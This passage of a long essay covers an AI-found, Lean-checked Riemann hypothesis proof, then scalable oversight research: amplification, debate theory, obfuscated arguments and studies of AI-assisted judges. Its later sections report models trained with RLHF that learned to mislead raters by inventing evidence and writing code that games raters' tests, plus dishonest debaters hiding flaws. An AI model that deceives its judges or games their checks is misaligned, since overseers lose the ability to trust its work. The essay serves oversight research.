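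Reading the statement properly also requires knowing how Mathlib defines the zeta function, so readers still rely on the people who wrote that definition. Fukui calls them the effective referees of Alpöge's theorem. They finished their work years before the theorem existed, so nobody could have shaped the definition to suit its proof. The statements about Dirichlet L-functions, however, came with the release itself, and Fukui's rule is that a statement deserves more scrutiny when whoever wrote the proof also chose the statement.

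A formal check can also show people exactly what they have failed to prove. Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, had written a sixty-page argument that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A referee declined to search it for errors and suggested putting it into Lean. When Fukui did so with the help of AI, he could complete the last step only by adding, as a separate assumption, a claim his manuscript had passed over. The proof had failed, but anyone who wanted to continue it now had a single claim to work on.

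### From a certificate to an explanation

For the Riemann hypothesis, people had the reverse problem. Every step of the proof was in the files, but they had to find out which steps mattered. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," Buzzard said, as McBurnett reports in *After the heroes* (2026).

The work began at once, and on 21 November Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, posted a 164-page guide that grew to 265 pages by the next day. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes it as a working draft that he wrote with three AI systems. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, supported by two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It then reduces the inequality to thirteen further hypotheses in the language of classical number theory. It proves none of the thirteen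 outright, so a reader can follow the overall argument but has to rely on the Lean files for the hardest part.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines and its readable edition about 300,000. At 500 lines a day, reading the original would take about 95 years, and reading the compact edition about five months. By the next day six kernels had accepted the compact edition, so people could be as sure of it as of the original. Most of the original's length was evidently unnecessary to the proof.

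People could also soon describe the overall plan. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated atlas, divides it into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that follow from it:

1. The estimate limits certain sums over prime numbers. Throughout ranges that start as far out as one likes, each sum stays below a bound only slightly larger than the square root of *x*, where *x* is the point up to which it counts.
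2. A zero to the right of the line would be incompatible with that limit, so there are no zeros to the right.
3. The zeros that matter come in mirror pairs on either side of the line. A zero to the left would have a partner to the right, so there are none on the left either.

Lean had separately checked the last two steps, with the estimate as an assumption. The estimate uses long chains of theta lifts, a construction that carries information between families of highly symmetrical functions. Claude suggested the chain length, about √*x*. A mathematician who reads that number in the files can verify that it works and still want to know why it is the right one, and whether the same technique would work on another problem.

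Later accounts stop at about the same place. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* that follows the Lean proof, Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide. According to its abstract, the paper does not derive the arithmetic bound the argument still needs. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians had crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre the evening before to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof. Three other mathematicians have proposed a Polymath project, an open online collaboration, whose goals include a human-readable proof.

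There is some reason to expect them to succeed. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao thought such a problem would likely need a new type of mathematics, or a link between areas that nobody had yet joined. Tony Zador, who is not a mathematician, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new type of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. If that holds up, people already have the concepts needed to explain the proof, though few of them know all of those concepts. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years.

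A readable account of a proof can mislead people about what a computer has checked. OpenAI's September result about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow came with both a written proof and a Lean proof. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the two did not correspond. Readers of the written proof might therefore have thought they were learning why a verified argument worked, when Lean had verified a different one. For the same reason, someone has to check any guide to the Riemann proof against the Lean files step by step.

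### Why proofs may pile up

Tao's essay *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (August 2026) had already described how such a situation could arise. He begins with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible and shows why each version of that goal falls short. Many of the solutions would be false, so someone must verify them. A verified proof might still be one that nobody understands, so someone must explain it clearly. Other mathematicians then have to digest the explanation, accept the result and use it in their own work. Finally, the result has to enter the standard theory of its field, in the form that students will learn. Tao calls this last stage canonicalisation and thinks it is the slowest and most valuable of the five.

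The Riemann proof took about six weeks to get through the first stage, according to the timeline in Alpöge's note, and a day to get through the second. The third was still under way in December. Tao expects "proof indigestion" wherever one stage runs faster than the next, with proofs piling up unverified, then unexplained, then unread. He also warns that over-polished AI writing can make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. Readers can tell where to slow down from a human author's awkward or unusually careful passages.

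OpenAI had already released more results than mathematicians could absorb. On 6 October it published over 700 manuscripts on nearly 400 families of problems, and Hadari and Koberda note that reactions ranged from enthusiasm to revulsion. According to Torres, *Quanta Magazine* counted 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. When Buzzard published his four questions in November, nobody had yet run the corresponding tests on many of these results. Neal McBurnett downloaded all the Lean proofs in the release and checked that they were internally consistent, but said he had not understood any of them. Tao found a similar backlog at the Erdős problems database, an online collection of open questions. It held dozens of proofs by AI, and no expert had volunteered to check a substantial number of them.

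People can understand an AI proof when they care enough to work through it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that in October AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the full one, and that human experts came to understand the argument. One of them called its implications "staggering". The full hypothesis drew dozens of volunteers with servers overnight, but the three-hundredth result in a bulk release is unlikely to attract any. Expert attention is probably scarcer than the capacity to check proofs, and finding proofs faster makes the shortage worse.

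### Does an unread proof count?

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to a finite list of configurations, too long for a person to check, and used a computer to check it. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that mathematicians expect a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person can read it through and see that it holds. Nobody could survey this one, so in his view anyone who accepted it was relying partly on an experiment with a machine, as a physicist might.

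Mathematicians gradually stopped worrying about the computer's role in proving the four-colour theorem. By Fukui's account, others found a simpler computer proof in 1997, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a general-purpose kernel could check, so people no longer had to trust a program written for this one problem. But they still could not survey the whole proof themselves, and Tymoczko's point applies more strongly to the Riemann proof. Appel and Haken knew why their strategy worked and left only the cases to the computer. Alpöge had the broad strategy and recognised the right setting for it, but Claude supplied decisive choices and much of the technical mathematics, which Alpöge had not mastered when he released the proof.

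De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that an argument no human can properly explain should not count as a proof. For most of history, they write, anyone who proved a theorem had to understand the ideas that made it true and could teach them to others. Proof also let people believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle they could check it themselves. Tao's view is milder. He would call a proof that no human can properly explain incomplete, even after formal verification, and would not publish a result unless its authors could give an expert talk on it.

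The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the solution, seems to be closer to Tao's view. On 6 December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reported that the institute would not pay on formal verification alone. Mathematicians must also understand the proof, and it must gain broad acceptance. The prize rules also require publication and a two-year wait. Fukui considers those rules out of date for problems like this one, because the institute wrote them when nobody could check correctness directly.

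The other side can first argue that people can use a theorem they cannot explain. In the 1970s Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime and proved that it always works if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds. We now know that it always works. Another fast test has been available since 2002 that needs no such assumption, but number theorists have proved many other results under the same condition, and they can now drop it from each one that needs only the version of the hypothesis that has been proved.

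Because of the certificate, people looking for an explanation of the Lean proof also know that there is a valid argument to find. Readers of an unchecked draft don't have that assurance. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Masullo wrote the draft for humans to read, but a reader could have spent months on it before discovering that it didn't work. Some number theorists are already discussing what the ideas in the Lean proof could make possible, and the Lean and Mathlib communities ended their statement by saying that they looked forward to explanations of those ideas.

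Both sides accept that people lack a full explanation, so part of this disagreement is about the word "proof". Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede are right that running a checker is different from seeing for oneself why a theorem holds. But "empty" seems too strong, because within two weeks people had shortened the proof more than a hundredfold, mapped it and begun to lecture on it. The achievement is large, though people have so far gained more knowledge than understanding from it.

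### Why mathematics is a favourable case

The checkers could replace the referees because correctness in mathematics has a formal test. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Most of what people need to judge about a society has no such test. Fukui points out that in medicine and the social sciences, a claim's correctness depends on data, measurement and the world as well as on the argument. A program can rerun an analysis, but it can't determine whether a measurement reflects what the researchers wanted to know.

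If an AI system designs a flood barrier and supplies a formal proof that a mathematical model of it will withstand a four-metre surge, engineers still have to find out whether the concrete matches the model and whether four metres is high enough. A proof checker can't determine either. The residents have to decide whether the protection is worth losing their beach. A correct proof would settle whether the model withstands the surge, which the engineers might never have been able to do by hand.

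Mathematicians also knew what they were asking, because they had agreed on the meaning of the Riemann hypothesis for more than a century, and Mathlib included a Lean statement of it before the proof arrived. People have no such statement of what they want from a society, just as they have no full counterpart to checkmate. If an AI system wrote one and proved that its plan met it, people would still have to read the statement and decide whether it left out something they cared about. They would do this without the long experience that let Buzzard and Ellenberg notice a problem at the number 1.

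Finally, mathematicians can wait years for an explanation without harming anyone, but the residents behind the flood barrier have to decide before the next storm.

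## Can people check work they could not have produced?

Most residents behind the flood barrier could not have designed it, and neither could the officials who approve it. They rely on the common assumption that checking work is easier than producing it. Scalable oversight depends on the same assumption, because people can supervise an AI system that outthinks them only if they can judge work beyond their own ability. Computer scientists have made parts of the assumption precise and have proved that, under demanding conditions, a weak judge can reach correct verdicts about very hard questions.

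### Where checking is easier

Suppose someone at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives this example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) and says nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. But given a list of 300 names, a computer can check all 44,850 pairs in well under a second.

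Computer scientists put a problem in the class P if a program can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They put it in NP if a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Most of them believe that NP contains problems that are not in P, but Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on 3 December 2026 that the question was still open. Anthropic and OpenAI had each announced a proof of a simpler, related conjecture a week earlier. An answer might not help an overseer much. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through a method too slow to use, or the two classes could differ while existing programs handle the cases people care about.

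A list of 300 names can prove that such a group exists, but nobody knows a comparably short proof that no such group exists. A checker can sometimes verify more by asking questions. Suppose a friend tells a colour-blind woman that two balls differ in colour. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to him again and asks whether she did. If the balls are identical, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that such questioning lets a polynomial-time checker verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies the idea to a person questioning a single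 language model. The person accepts a claim only after it passes checks that each have a limited chance of passing a false claim.

Shamir's method turns the question into algebra, and nobody knows how to do that with a person's judgement of an essay or a business plan. For tasks like these, it is a working assumption that checking is easier than producing. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly make this assumption in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, for many tasks but not all. One exception they give is asking whether a bridge is safe, where checking a "yes" takes almost as much work as finding the answer. They think that asking for an explanation makes checking easier again, since an explanation is usually easier to judge than to write.

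Work is easier to check in some fields than in others. In an essay on automating AI safety research, Carlsmith expects people to judge such research well when they can see whether a number went up, and fairly well when they can run experiments or check the mathematics. He is much less confident about philosophy and futurism, where people can do little to check a claim except think about it. He also finds it hard to see how AI could help ordinary online workers evaluate new research in string theory.

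### Building up from easier questions

Amplification makes a hard question manageable by splitting it into easier ones. In the version that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe, a human expert works with an AI model that at first answers at random. Four processes run side by side:

1. The expert takes a question, passes smaller questions to copies of the model, and combines the answers.
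2. A second model learns to imitate how the expert splits questions and combines answers.
3. This imitator, working with copies of the first model, answers many more questions.
4. The first model trains on those answers until it can produce them directly.

At first the model is no help, so the expert can answer only simple questions. Once the model has learned to answer those, the expert can delegate them and answer slightly harder ones, which the model then learns. In a podcast interview with AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes describes the result as a growing tree. The first model imitates a person doing a small task, the next imitates a person helped by a team of such models, and each repetition adds a level. If everyone splits a question into ten, a model that has learned six levels of delegation imitates a team of more than a million people.

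Christiano and his co-authors tested the procedure on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest route between two points in a network. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved questions. But Christiano and his co-authors acknowledge that the experiments give no evidence that people can split up realistic tasks, because a hand-written program did the splitting.

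In recursive reward modelling, AI agents help people rate the work of other agents. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, describes how people train a first agent with their own unaided ratings. That agent then helps them rate a second agent on harder tasks, the second helps them rate a third, and so on. If the third agent designs a bus network, for example, earlier agents might check its passenger forecasts and its budget, and a human planner would use their reports to rate the design. Errors can carry forward because each stage relies on the one before. If the first agent overlooks a certain kind of cost overrun, the second can earn good ratings for budgets that contain it, and will then help to judge the third.

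### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a debate in which two AI systems state their answers to a question and take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks a winner. Training rewards each system only for winning, so each has a reason to point out what the other left out.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the choice of a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The debaters follow one line of argument until they reach a point the judge can settle, so they never list everything relevant to the choice. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether this is true in a given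 setting.

To find out how much such a judge could settle in principle, they replaced the human with a polynomial-time program *H* that labels a statement true or false. The questions *q* that *H* can answer alone are those in P. If Alice may show *H* one argument *x*, the judge can settle questions in NP, where the answer is yes when

∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*),

that is, when some argument passes the check. If Bob may reply with *y*, the condition becomes

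∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*),

which means that Alice has an argument that survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues showed that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, and both sides play perfectly, debate can settle any question in PSPACE. The best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns is one such question. A novice can't tell whether a move is good, but can watch two perfect players finish the game from there and count the score.

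An example about accounts shows how such a weak judge can settle a dispute. Alice claims that a ledger of a million entries adds up to £84,210,000, but the true total is £84,209,100. The judge asks her for the totals of the two halves, and she gives £42,100,000 and £42,110,000. She would lose at once if these did not add up to her original figure. They do, but since that figure is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too. Bob, who has added up both halves, says which one. Alice then divides that half, and Bob chooses again. After ten rounds they are arguing about fewer than a thousand entries, and after 20 rounds only one, which the judge checks against its receipt.

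The judge has done 20 additions and looked at one receipt. Checking every entry at five seconds each would have taken about 174 eight-hour days. If Alice's figures had all been right, Bob could have chosen either half in every round and still ended at an entry that matched its receipt.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any question debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. One debater writes out an entire calculation, the other points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation of a million elementary steps, the judge reads at most about 23 bits, most of which give the location of the disputed step.

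These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power who never miss a winning reply. In practice, training may never find a winning strategy, in which case the strategy is of little use to a judge. Irving and colleagues call the link with PSPACE an analogy and do not expect trained models to solve every problem in that class. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) warns against inferring from the theorem that a person could supervise models that solve all those problems, and argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning.

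### When nobody can find the false half

Bob won the ledger dispute because he could add up each half himself. Suppose instead that tracing an entry to its receipt takes a day, so neither debater can check more than a few. Bob has seen thousands of ledgers and can tell that this total is too high, but he can't explain to the judge how he knows. Alice also knows the total is too high, but she doesn't know which entry is false, so she gives plausible figures for the two halves and claims that both are right. Bob can only guess which half is wrong. If there is one false entry, his chance of picking the half that contains it in all 20 rounds is about one in a million, so almost every debate would end at a genuine receipt and Alice would win.

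The judge can't solve this by siding with Bob, because a dishonest Bob could make the same complaint about a correct total. In both cases, Bob insists that there is a mistake somewhere but can't say where, and he loses when the last entry turns out to be fine.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that this problem kept arising when people debated physics questions in front of human judges. They named it the obfuscated arguments problem. A debater can build an obfuscated argument without knowing where its flaw lies. She starts from the answer she has to defend and picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. She argues that the claim supports her answer, then repeats the process with more claims. If the answer is wrong, ten independent claims of this kind have about a one in a thousand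 chance of all being true, so she has almost certainly relied on a falsehood that neither side can locate.

Barnes and Christiano also gave an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that a fast test shows to be composite, though nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that the number has no factors below some number X and no factors above X. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that finding factors is much harder than running the test. They were more worried about the physics arguments, because they could not find a feature that set the dishonest ones apart.

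Researchers studying debate concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to search for flaws, or robust enough to fail only when it contains many of them. An expert may have good reason to be 90 per cent sure of something and still be unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The expert's concepts keep the reasoning short, and without them it can become extremely long.

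The 2018 theorem assumed that an honest debater could simulate an exponential number of steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) made the first repair in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They designed debates that an honest debater can win with a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. To keep the debate honest, the debater has to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this form can be far too long to produce even when the AI's own version is short.

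### Betting on the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces a form of debate that no longer requires Bob to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each of these is to be true. Alice then chooses one and says whether his estimate is too high, too low or about right. They repeat the process with the chosen claim until they reach one simple enough for the human judge to assess. Alice gets a larger reward the further off Bob's estimate was, but only if she named the right direction.

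A single round shows why obfuscation no longer gives Alice an advantage. Suppose Alice divides the ledger into ten parts, one of them false, and nobody knows which one. Bob gives each part a 90 per cent chance of being correct. If Alice picks a part and bets that his estimate is too low, nine times out of ten the part is correct and she gains 0.1. The other time she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. If all ten parts are correct and Alice knows it, she gains 0.1 every time. The judge can therefore reward honesty without finding the false part. In the full version, each round also tests whether Bob's new estimates agree with his earlier ones, and the stakes rise so that an honest Alice who catches him late recovers her losses.

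An honest Alice is sure to win only if she knows whether each smaller claim she makes is true and her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. Otherwise, she may lose even when she is right. A dishonest Alice still loses on average. The procedure therefore errs towards caution, and a city that used it might reject a sound flood barrier because the argument for it was unstable.

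The theorem also requires Bob to have somewhat more computing power than Alice and to be able to use her abilities at every step of his calculation. These conditions fit a debate between two copies of one model better than a debate against a different, stronger model. The computing power Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of parts in each split, so Alice has to keep that number small. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the current authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

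*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler design for the same class of problems. Bob can either object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses if he is right, or pick one of her smaller claims to pursue. Suppose that a conclusion holds if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have roughly a one in four chance of catching her, even if he has no idea where the flaws are. If she had said that 50 papers support it, a single error would overturn the conclusion, and Bob could object that her argument is too sensitive.

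If each paper rests in the same way on 99 further pieces of evidence, and each of those on 99 more, the whole argument has 970,299 pieces at the lowest level, nearly as many as the ledger has entries. Bob's chance of reaching a false piece is still about one in 64, so 200 debates would catch Alice about 96 per cent of the time. But the ledger's total is right only if both halves are right at every level, so Bob's chance halves with each round and falls to about one in a million, no better than checking receipts at random.

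Li and colleagues also proved that no design can do better by more than a constant factor if it uses only the judge's verdicts and no information about how the judge reaches them. In the easy version of the ledger dispute, Bob had done all the work himself by adding up a million entries. Li and colleagues' result improves on the 2025 one in two other ways. It holds for each question separately, whereas the earlier guarantee held only on average over many questions, and each debater does best by being honest, whatever the other does.

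A well-supported conclusion in medicine or history can often survive the loss of a few sources, but one false step invalidates a long proof. The 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate suggests using a proof checker such as Lean for the mathematical parts of a problem and debate for the rest. Nobody has shown how many of the questions that matter to a society have stable arguments, meaning ones that can withstand small errors. For example, one weak joint might or might not make a flood barrier fail.

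### Judges, values and time

All these theorems assume that the judge answers the small questions correctly. Occasional mistakes do little harm if judges make them independently. If three judges are each right 90 per cent of the time, for example, the majority is right about 97 per cent of the time. Shared mistakes are more dangerous. If every judge counts refunds as income, a debater trained to win will learn to steer disputes towards refunds, and adding judges won't help. The 2025 paper's unsolved problems include systematic human error and the possibility that debaters could hide information in the smaller claims. Whether real judges do better with debate than without it is an empirical question.

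The theorems apply less well to questions of value, because *H* has to return the same verdict on a statement whoever is asking. A debate can establish that the passport will arrive in time, but the traveller has to decide whether Bali's beaches are better than an Alaskan summer. When a thousand residents want different things from a flood barrier, somebody has to decide how to weigh their wishes. Leike and colleagues call the question of whose preferences an AI system should follow obviously important, but leave it outside the scope of their work. Christiano and his co-authors observe that in amplification, too, the larger answer an expert assembles from smaller ones usually contains value judgements as well as facts, and the model learns both.

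Outcomes that take decades are also hard to judge because nobody can observe them yet. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin came up heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Similarly, nobody today can observe the condition of a coastline in 2076. Two debaters could still argue about a computer simulation of it. If the simulation covers 50 years in daily steps, halving the disputed period 15 times would narrow it to a single day, which an engineer could check. Like a formal proof about the flood barrier, the verdict would apply only to the model. Waiting for the real outcome gives feedback too slowly for training, as Christiano and his co-authors say of economic policy. Developers then tend to use something they can measure sooner, such as how satisfied people say they are, and a system that optimizes this measure strongly enough may learn to manipulate the reports.

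A judge can also reach the right verdict and understand very little. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman hopes that people will fully understand why an answer is correct whenever they rely on it. The theorems guarantee less than this. Irving and colleagues describe the reason for an answer as the whole tree of possible arguments and replies, and the judge sees only one path through it. At the end of the ledger dispute, the judge knows that one entry does not match its receipt and that Alice's total is therefore unreliable, but has learned nothing about why the company's spending has risen.

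## Do AI assistants make human judges more accurate?

The theorems about debate assume a judge who answers the small questions correctly, but real judges run out of time, lack background knowledge and believe confident speakers. Since 2022, researchers have given hundreds of people AI help with hard questions and counted their mistakes. The help often raises the average score, but it also tends to make people worse at noticing the AI's errors, and catching those errors is the main reason to have an overseer.

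### Testing oversight before anyone needs it

If a system is better than everyone at a task, nobody can easily tell whether its overseer judged it correctly. In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested a way to study this problem early, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that an AI model can do better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts then score the result. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound advice from a model that has learned from both medical research and a lot of nonsense about health.

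Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Published answer keys replaced the experts, and participants could chat with the model but not retrain it. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. Others came from QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story.

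| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, voting by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did unaided. They did this by asking the model for facts and definitions before revealing the question, restarting the conversation to see whether its answer would change, and asking for quotations they could look up in the story.

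The experiment was small, with four people on each task. Each group originally had five, but Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each who did better unaided than the model, because the experiment was meant to test people who do worse than the model on their own. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which tactics worked. Their confidence grew more than their accuracy; on the exam questions, average confidence rose by 26 points and accuracy by 18. The group gave 84 answers with 99 per cent confidence, the highest the scoring allowed, and 81 per cent of those were right.

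### One adviser or two

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same stories but never showed them to the judges. Two copies of a model that had the story argued for different answers, and a tool marked which of their quotations were genuine. Other judges heard from a single "consultant", a model that argued for the wrong answer half the time. Human judges chose correctly 88 per cent of the time after a debate, 78 per cent after hearing a consultant and 60 per cent with only the question.

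Khan and colleagues also made the advisers more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model scored as most likely to convince the judge. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters led the judge to the right answer more often, but more persuasive consultants did so less often. In a debate, when one adviser argues persuasively for the wrong answer, its opponent can quote the passage it leaves out.

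A rater whose approval helps train a language model is usually in the position of someone listening to a consultant. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how such training affects raters' judgments. They trained small models on questions about stories and on programming problems, then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computing students to judge the models' answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes for each answer and the students had ten.

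After the models were trained, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of their programs, although the programs were barely more often correct. The share of the students' verdicts that were wrong rose from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent. On story questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, Wen and colleagues found that readers accepted 41.0 per cent of the earlier answers and 65.1 per cent of the later ones. Nobody had asked the models to deceive anyone, but the trained models selected or made up supporting evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read and passed the tests that raters tended to write.

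The programming result is partly a product of the experiment's design. Wen and colleagues noticed that students usually tried two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. The story result is harder to attribute to the design, because it also appeared when the reward came from a general record of which chatbot answers people prefer. More time would probably have helped the readers, but developers need a very large number of ratings and can't pay for an afternoon of work on each.

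However, adding an opponent may not be enough if the judge already has all the information. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise the earlier evidence in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Khan's debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weaker AI models judge stronger ones, and found that without a hidden text, debate was not consistently more accurate than letting the judge answer directly. A superhuman system will often have the advantage because it reasons better, and debaters would then have no hidden text to quote to the judge.

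Carro and colleagues ran their own experiment with 507 people and no hidden text. They had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about ten scientific and technological developments that few members of the public know well, such as mirror life, and arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Among those who judged the debated question alone, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

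This is the best recent evidence that debate helps human judges, but the effect is modest. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and it finished only nine points ahead of the consultancy group. Guessing at random between the two statements would have scored 50 per cent. Carro and colleagues did better by combining several people's answers in a confidence-weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Having people discuss the debate before deciding did not improve accuracy.

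Debate did not reliably help when AI models were the judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop could be chance. Carro and colleagues also had panels of seven AI judges discuss their verdicts, after instructing some to start from a true belief and others from a false one. When all seven were copies of one model, outvoted judges switched from the right verdict to the wrong one 16.5 per cent of the time, and from wrong to right only 8.6 per cent of the time. On panels of different models, they switched from right to wrong 11.1 per cent of the time and from wrong to right 27.8 per cent of the time. If a company replaces its human judges with many copies of one model, a mistaken majority may therefore persuade the correct minority to change its verdict.

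### What help does to the judge's own eye

An assistant can also look for mistakes without arguing for an answer. OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to critique computer code. In a test described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors added subtle bugs to programs that ChatGPT had written and recorded them, so the researchers knew of at least one fault in each program. CriticGPT found many more of these bugs than experienced contractors did, though the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each review.

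Contractors who worked from CriticGPT's critique wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. The assisted reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, but they included fewer imaginary bugs. So the people contributed mainly by removing false alarms. This is useful, but it depends on being able to tell false alarms from real bugs. The programs were also short, and McAleese and colleagues did not investigate bugs that spread across many lines and are hard to explain.

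*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared how well people and an AI fact-checker could judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Both could search the web. The AI was right about 87.7 per cent of the sentences, and people were right about 80.6 per cent when several of them voted. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, people were right about 71.3 per cent and the AI about 60.5 per cent. Using people's judgments for only those 280 sentences raised accuracy across the whole set to 89.3 per cent.

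Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of helping people judge the doubtful sentences, each with a separate group of raters. Unaided raters were right about 71.3 per cent of the sentences the AI had judged correctly and 61.5 per cent of those it had misjudged. Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict were right about 86 per cent of the sentences the AI had judged correctly, but did significantly worse than unaided raters on those it had misjudged. They were more likely to agree with the AI whether or not it was right, so their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

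Raters who saw only the search results and the AI's chosen quotations were 79.3 per cent accurate when the AI was right and 64.0 per cent accurate when it was wrong. No other kind of help clearly improved accuracy in one of these cases without reducing it in the other. Showing raters two opposing AI arguments did not change accuracy in either case. When a larger group of raters used the quotations to judge the doubtful sentences, accuracy across the whole set reached 91.3 per cent.

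In a later round, practice had raised the unaided raters' individual accuracy on the full set from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. The quotations no longer helped raters, and the AI's full output, which included its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate. An assistant that helps beginners may need to be changed or removed as they improve.

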